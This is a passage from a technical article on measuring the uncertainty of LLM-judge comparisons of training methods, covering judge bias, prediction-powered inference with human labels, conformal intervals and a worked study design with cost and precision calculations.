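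None of these experiments measured pairwise win rates, so they can't supply a value of σ for AlpacaEval. Different seeds also don't always mean different training runs. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), the five seeds control how a trained model samples its answers, so they show how much the answers vary but not how much a new training run would change the result.

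Pairing can help here too, because when two methods start from the same SFT model and see the data in the same order, some of the random variation affects both and cancels out. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports the gain from DPO for each of five seeds, comparing each DPO model with the SFT model from the same seed. The average gain was 0.089, with a standard deviation of only 0.010.

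### More verdicts don't remove bias

Collecting more verdicts averages out a judge's noise but not its bias. As an example of noise, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini reversed 8% of its verdicts at temperature 1.

Suppose people prefer method A to method B in 49% of comparisons, but a judge's bias adds 3 points to A's win rate. With 805 verdicts, the judge's verdicts put A's win rate at about 52%, plus or minus 3.5 points, so the researcher can't tell which method is better. With 80,500 verdicts, the estimate is still about 52%, but the margin of error shrinks to 0.35 points, and the researcher becomes wrongly confident that A is better.

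*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) constructs an extreme case in which a judge ranks models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy, however many questions it marks. The judge answers yes-or-no questions and marks a model right whenever the model agrees with it. Every model is right wherever the judge is right, and also on some questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks each of those extra correct answers as an error, so more accurate models score lower.

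Han and Kim measured how often more verdicts would help. They took the 23 pairs of systems in which Arena's voters gave one system a win rate of at least 60%. For each pair, they drew 1,000 random samples of 25, 50 and 100 comparisons and looked for the smallest size at which at least 95% of the samples favoured the system the voters preferred. The table shows how many pairs needed each size.

| Source of verdicts | 25 | 50 or 100 | Not reached |
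|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 4 | 16 |

Haiku and Flash-Lite needed 25 verdicts on every pair but one, while the voters needed at least 50 on eight pairs. Where these two judges shared the voters' preference, their verdicts were less noisy than individual votes. But Sonnet, Opus and Luna failed to recover the human preference on 26%, 35% and 70% of the pairs. In some of these cases the judge's win rate was merely close to 50%, and a much larger sample might have recovered the preference. Where the win rate was on the wrong side of 50%, more verdicts would only have made the wrong answer more certain. Han and Kim conclude that the choice of judge matters more than the sample size, and suggest using a small set of human labels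 to choose the judge.

These pairs were easier to tell apart than training methods usually are. To identify the better of two systems 95% of the time, a researcher needs about 70 unbiased verdicts if the better system's true win rate is 60%, but about 1,700 if it is 52%.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

Human labels can also correct a judge's bias directly. Boyeau, Yosef and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, apply a statistical technique called prediction-powered inference, which is a different method from Arena's AutoEval. The judge gives verdicts on a large number of comparisons, and people label a small random sample from the same source. Let h be method A's win rate with people on the n labelled comparisons, jₙ its win rate with the judge on those same comparisons, and j_N its win rate with the judge on the N others. The estimate is

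λ × j_N + (h − λ × jₙ).

The first term is the judge's estimate and the second corrects its bias. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the judge's verdicts affect the result. Suppose the judge prefers A in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. On 500 others, the judge prefers A in 59% and people prefer it in 52%. With λ = 1, the corrected win rate is 60 + (52 − 59) = 53%. This is one point above the human figure because the judge preferred A one point less often in the labelled sample than in the rest, which suggests that the sample was slightly less favourable to A.

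For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor. A poor judge only makes it less precise. If N is so large that the error in j_N is negligible, the variance is

(Var(s) − 2λ Cov(s, t) + λ² Var(t)) / n,

where s is a person's verdict and t the judge's, each 1 if it favours A and 0 if not. The best weight is λ = Cov(s, t) / Var(t). The variance then falls to Var(s)(1 − ρ²)/n, where ρ is the correlation between s and t, so n human labels are worth

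n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. If both people and the judge choose each method half the time, ρ is 2a − 1, where a is how often they agree.

| Agreement | Correlation ρ | Value of one human label, λ = 1 | Value of one human label, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.3 | 0.71 | 1.10 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 1.67 | 1.96 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 5.00 | 5.26 |

If a judge agrees with human labels 75% of the time, combining 300 human labels with unlimited judge verdicts is as informative as having 400 human labels alone. This requires giving the verdicts the right weight. Otherwise they add no information at 75% agreement, and verdicts from a weaker judge make the estimate worse.

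Boyeau and colleagues tested the technique on 3,355 comparisons between six models, each with human and GPT-4 preferences. They repeatedly hid most of the human labels and tried to recover the models' Bradley–Terry strengths. Adding GPT-4's preferences helped as much as collecting 20% to 25% more human labels. For the simpler task of estimating one model's average win rate, it helped as much as collecting up to 50% more.

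The labelled comparisons must be representative. If people label only the comparisons that look risky, as Ba and colleagues propose, the correction will be wrong for the rest unless the researcher reweights the labels. Labels on other models' answers are also unsuitable, because a judge may be biased towards one training method and not another. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's rates of true and false positives into the estimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives another corrected estimate and an algorithm for deciding which kinds of responses people should label.

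### Can correction do better than halving the labels?

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on all such corrections. Let b be the evaluated model's true score, such as the share of questions it answers correctly, and let a be how often the judge's marks agree with the true ones. If

0.5 ≤ a ≤ b,

then no unbiased correction can make a human label worth more than two. The condition is meant to describe a judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, on tasks where judging is about as hard as answering. The theorem also assumes that every mark is either right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that the correction doesn't use the content of the questions.

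The first of the proof's two steps uses the Cramér–Rao bound, which limits how precise an unbiased estimate can be, to show that no such estimate is more precise than prediction-powered inference with the best λ. A human label is therefore worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels.

The second step finds the largest ρ² under the condition above. For fixed a and b, the only free quantity is q, the share of wrong answers that the judge correctly marks as wrong. The maximum lies at q = 0 or q = 1. At q = 0, ρ² is at most 1/9. At q = 1, ρ² is largest when a = b, the highest value allowed for a, and then equals (2b − 1)/(2b). This approaches 1/2 as b approaches 1, so ρ² never exceeds 1/2 and the judge never makes one human label worth more than two.

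An example shows why. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge is wrong about 10 of the 100 answers, the best case is that the judge catches all 10 wrong answers and also rejects 10 correct ones. Half of the answers it rejects are then correct, so people still have to sort the correct ones from the wrong ones. Here ρ² is 0.8/1.8 = 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. Dorner and colleagues show that a better judge, one that makes half as many mistakes as the model, could raise this limit to four with prediction-powered inference.

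The condition usually fails for two rival training methods, because b is then a win rate close to 50% and almost any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. The general limit of 1/(1 − ρ²) still applies, and for balanced outcomes it exceeds two only when agreement is above 85%. In Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench data, two people agreed only 81% of the time, even with ties excluded. Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit for GPT-4 as a judge on those data and found that it was below two for all six models. A judge can therefore realistically save at most half the human labels when comparing training methods too, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this limit.

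### Intervals that include the judge's errors

Kargi and Salinas estimate how far a judge's rating of a new model is likely to be from the human rating, using human votes only on older models. Their first step is Soft-Elo, the correction described earlier, which turns score differences into probabilities. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, a one-point lead in the average score becomes only a 59% chance of winning, and even a six-point lead becomes a 90% chance.

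The second step, split conformal prediction, turns the judge's past errors into an interval. For each older model i, the researchers divide the gap between its judge rating and its human rating by the judge rating's standard error:

Sᵢ = |judge ratingᵢ − human ratingᵢ| / SEᵢ.

For a 90% interval from 27 older models, they set q to the 26th smallest of these values. The interval for a new model is its judge rating plus or minus q times its own standard error. If q is 4 and the standard error is 10 Elo points, the interval extends 40 points either way. An ordinary confidence interval would extend only about 16 points, because it ignores the judge's bias.

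| Judge | Interval width with wins and losses (Elo) | Interval width with Soft-Elo (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 261 | 78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 249 | 133 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 244 | 75 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 235 | 143 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 220 | 78 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 212 | 74 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 187 | 103 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 132 | 78 |

These are median widths, averaged over five random splits of the 55 models. Soft-Elo made the intervals 39% to 70% narrower, and they still contained the human rating 92% to 96% of the time.

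Even the narrowest interval, 37 Elo points either way, is wide for comparing training methods, since it covers win rates from about 45% to 55% against an equally rated opponent. The judge might make similar errors on two models that share a base model, and those errors would partly cancel when the two are compared, but the intervals can't show this.

The 90% guarantee also assumes that the new model is exchangeable with the older ones, meaning roughly that it could have been any one of them. A model trained on the judge's own labels breaks this assumption because it has been trained to match that particular judge's preferences. Kargi and Salinas add that the guarantee holds on average over models and may fail for a particular group of them.

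### A worked comparison of two methods

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people prefer models trained with method A to those trained with method B, and considers a 54% win rate worth detecting.

1. Write down the judge, its prompt, the treatment of ties and the analysis before seeing any test results.
2. Start both methods from the same SFT model and the same preference pairs. If the methods will eventually learn from human feedback, use human labels in training.
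3. Give both methods the same tuning budget, and choose their settings on instructions that play no part in the final test.
4. Train ten new models with each method and pair them by seed.
5. Draw 6,000 new instructions at random from the kind of requests that matter, and give 600 to each pair of models.
6. Have a judge unrelated to the models or the training labels compare A's answer with B's on every instruction, in both orders.
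7. Have people label a random 150 comparisons from each pair of models, one person per comparison.

Comparing two models directly, instead of comparing each with a reference model, halves the number of verdicts. One label on each of 1,500 comparisons gives a more precise win rate than three labels on each of 500, because it covers more instructions.

To predict the precision, assume that the judge and people agree 75% of the time and that the win rate varies by 1.5 points between pairs of runs. The sampling variance, in squared percentage points, is

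(2,500 / 1,500) × (1 − 0.25 × 4,500 / 6,000) = 1.35.

Seeds add 1.5² / 10 = 0.23 to the variance, so the standard error is √1.58, or 1.26 points. In the real analysis, the researcher would calculate the corrected win rate for each pair of runs and take the standard error from the spread of the ten results, which includes both kinds of variation. With only ten results, the 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors either way, or 2.8 points, instead of 1.96 standard errors. This design would detect a true win rate of 54% about 80% of the time. With a single run of each method, the standard error would be 1.9 points, and the researcher could not measure the part due to seeds.

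Adding the judge saves only a little money, even though its verdicts are cheap. Han and Kim paid about $157 for some 60,000 verdicts, or roughly $5 per 1,000 comparisons judged in both orders. At that price, and at the $300 per 1,000 human labels that Dubois and colleagues paid, the verdicts and human labels together would cost about $480. Reaching the same precision with people alone would take about 1,850 labels and cost $554. A pilot with 100 human labels would show whether the judge agrees with people often enough to be worth including, since at 65% agreement it would add almost nothing.

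Suppose people prefer A in 54% of the labelled comparisons. The judge prefers A in 59% of those and in 57% of the other 4,500. With 4,500 unlabelled comparisons instead of an unlimited number, the best λ is 0.5 / (1 + 1,500/4,500) = 0.375, and the corrected win rate is

0.375 × 57 + (54 − 0.375 × 59) = 53.3%.

If the standard error turns out as predicted, the 95% interval runs from 50.4% to 56.1%, so the researcher can report that people prefer A, though perhaps only slightly. The judge alone would have given A 57.5%, more than doubling its lead.
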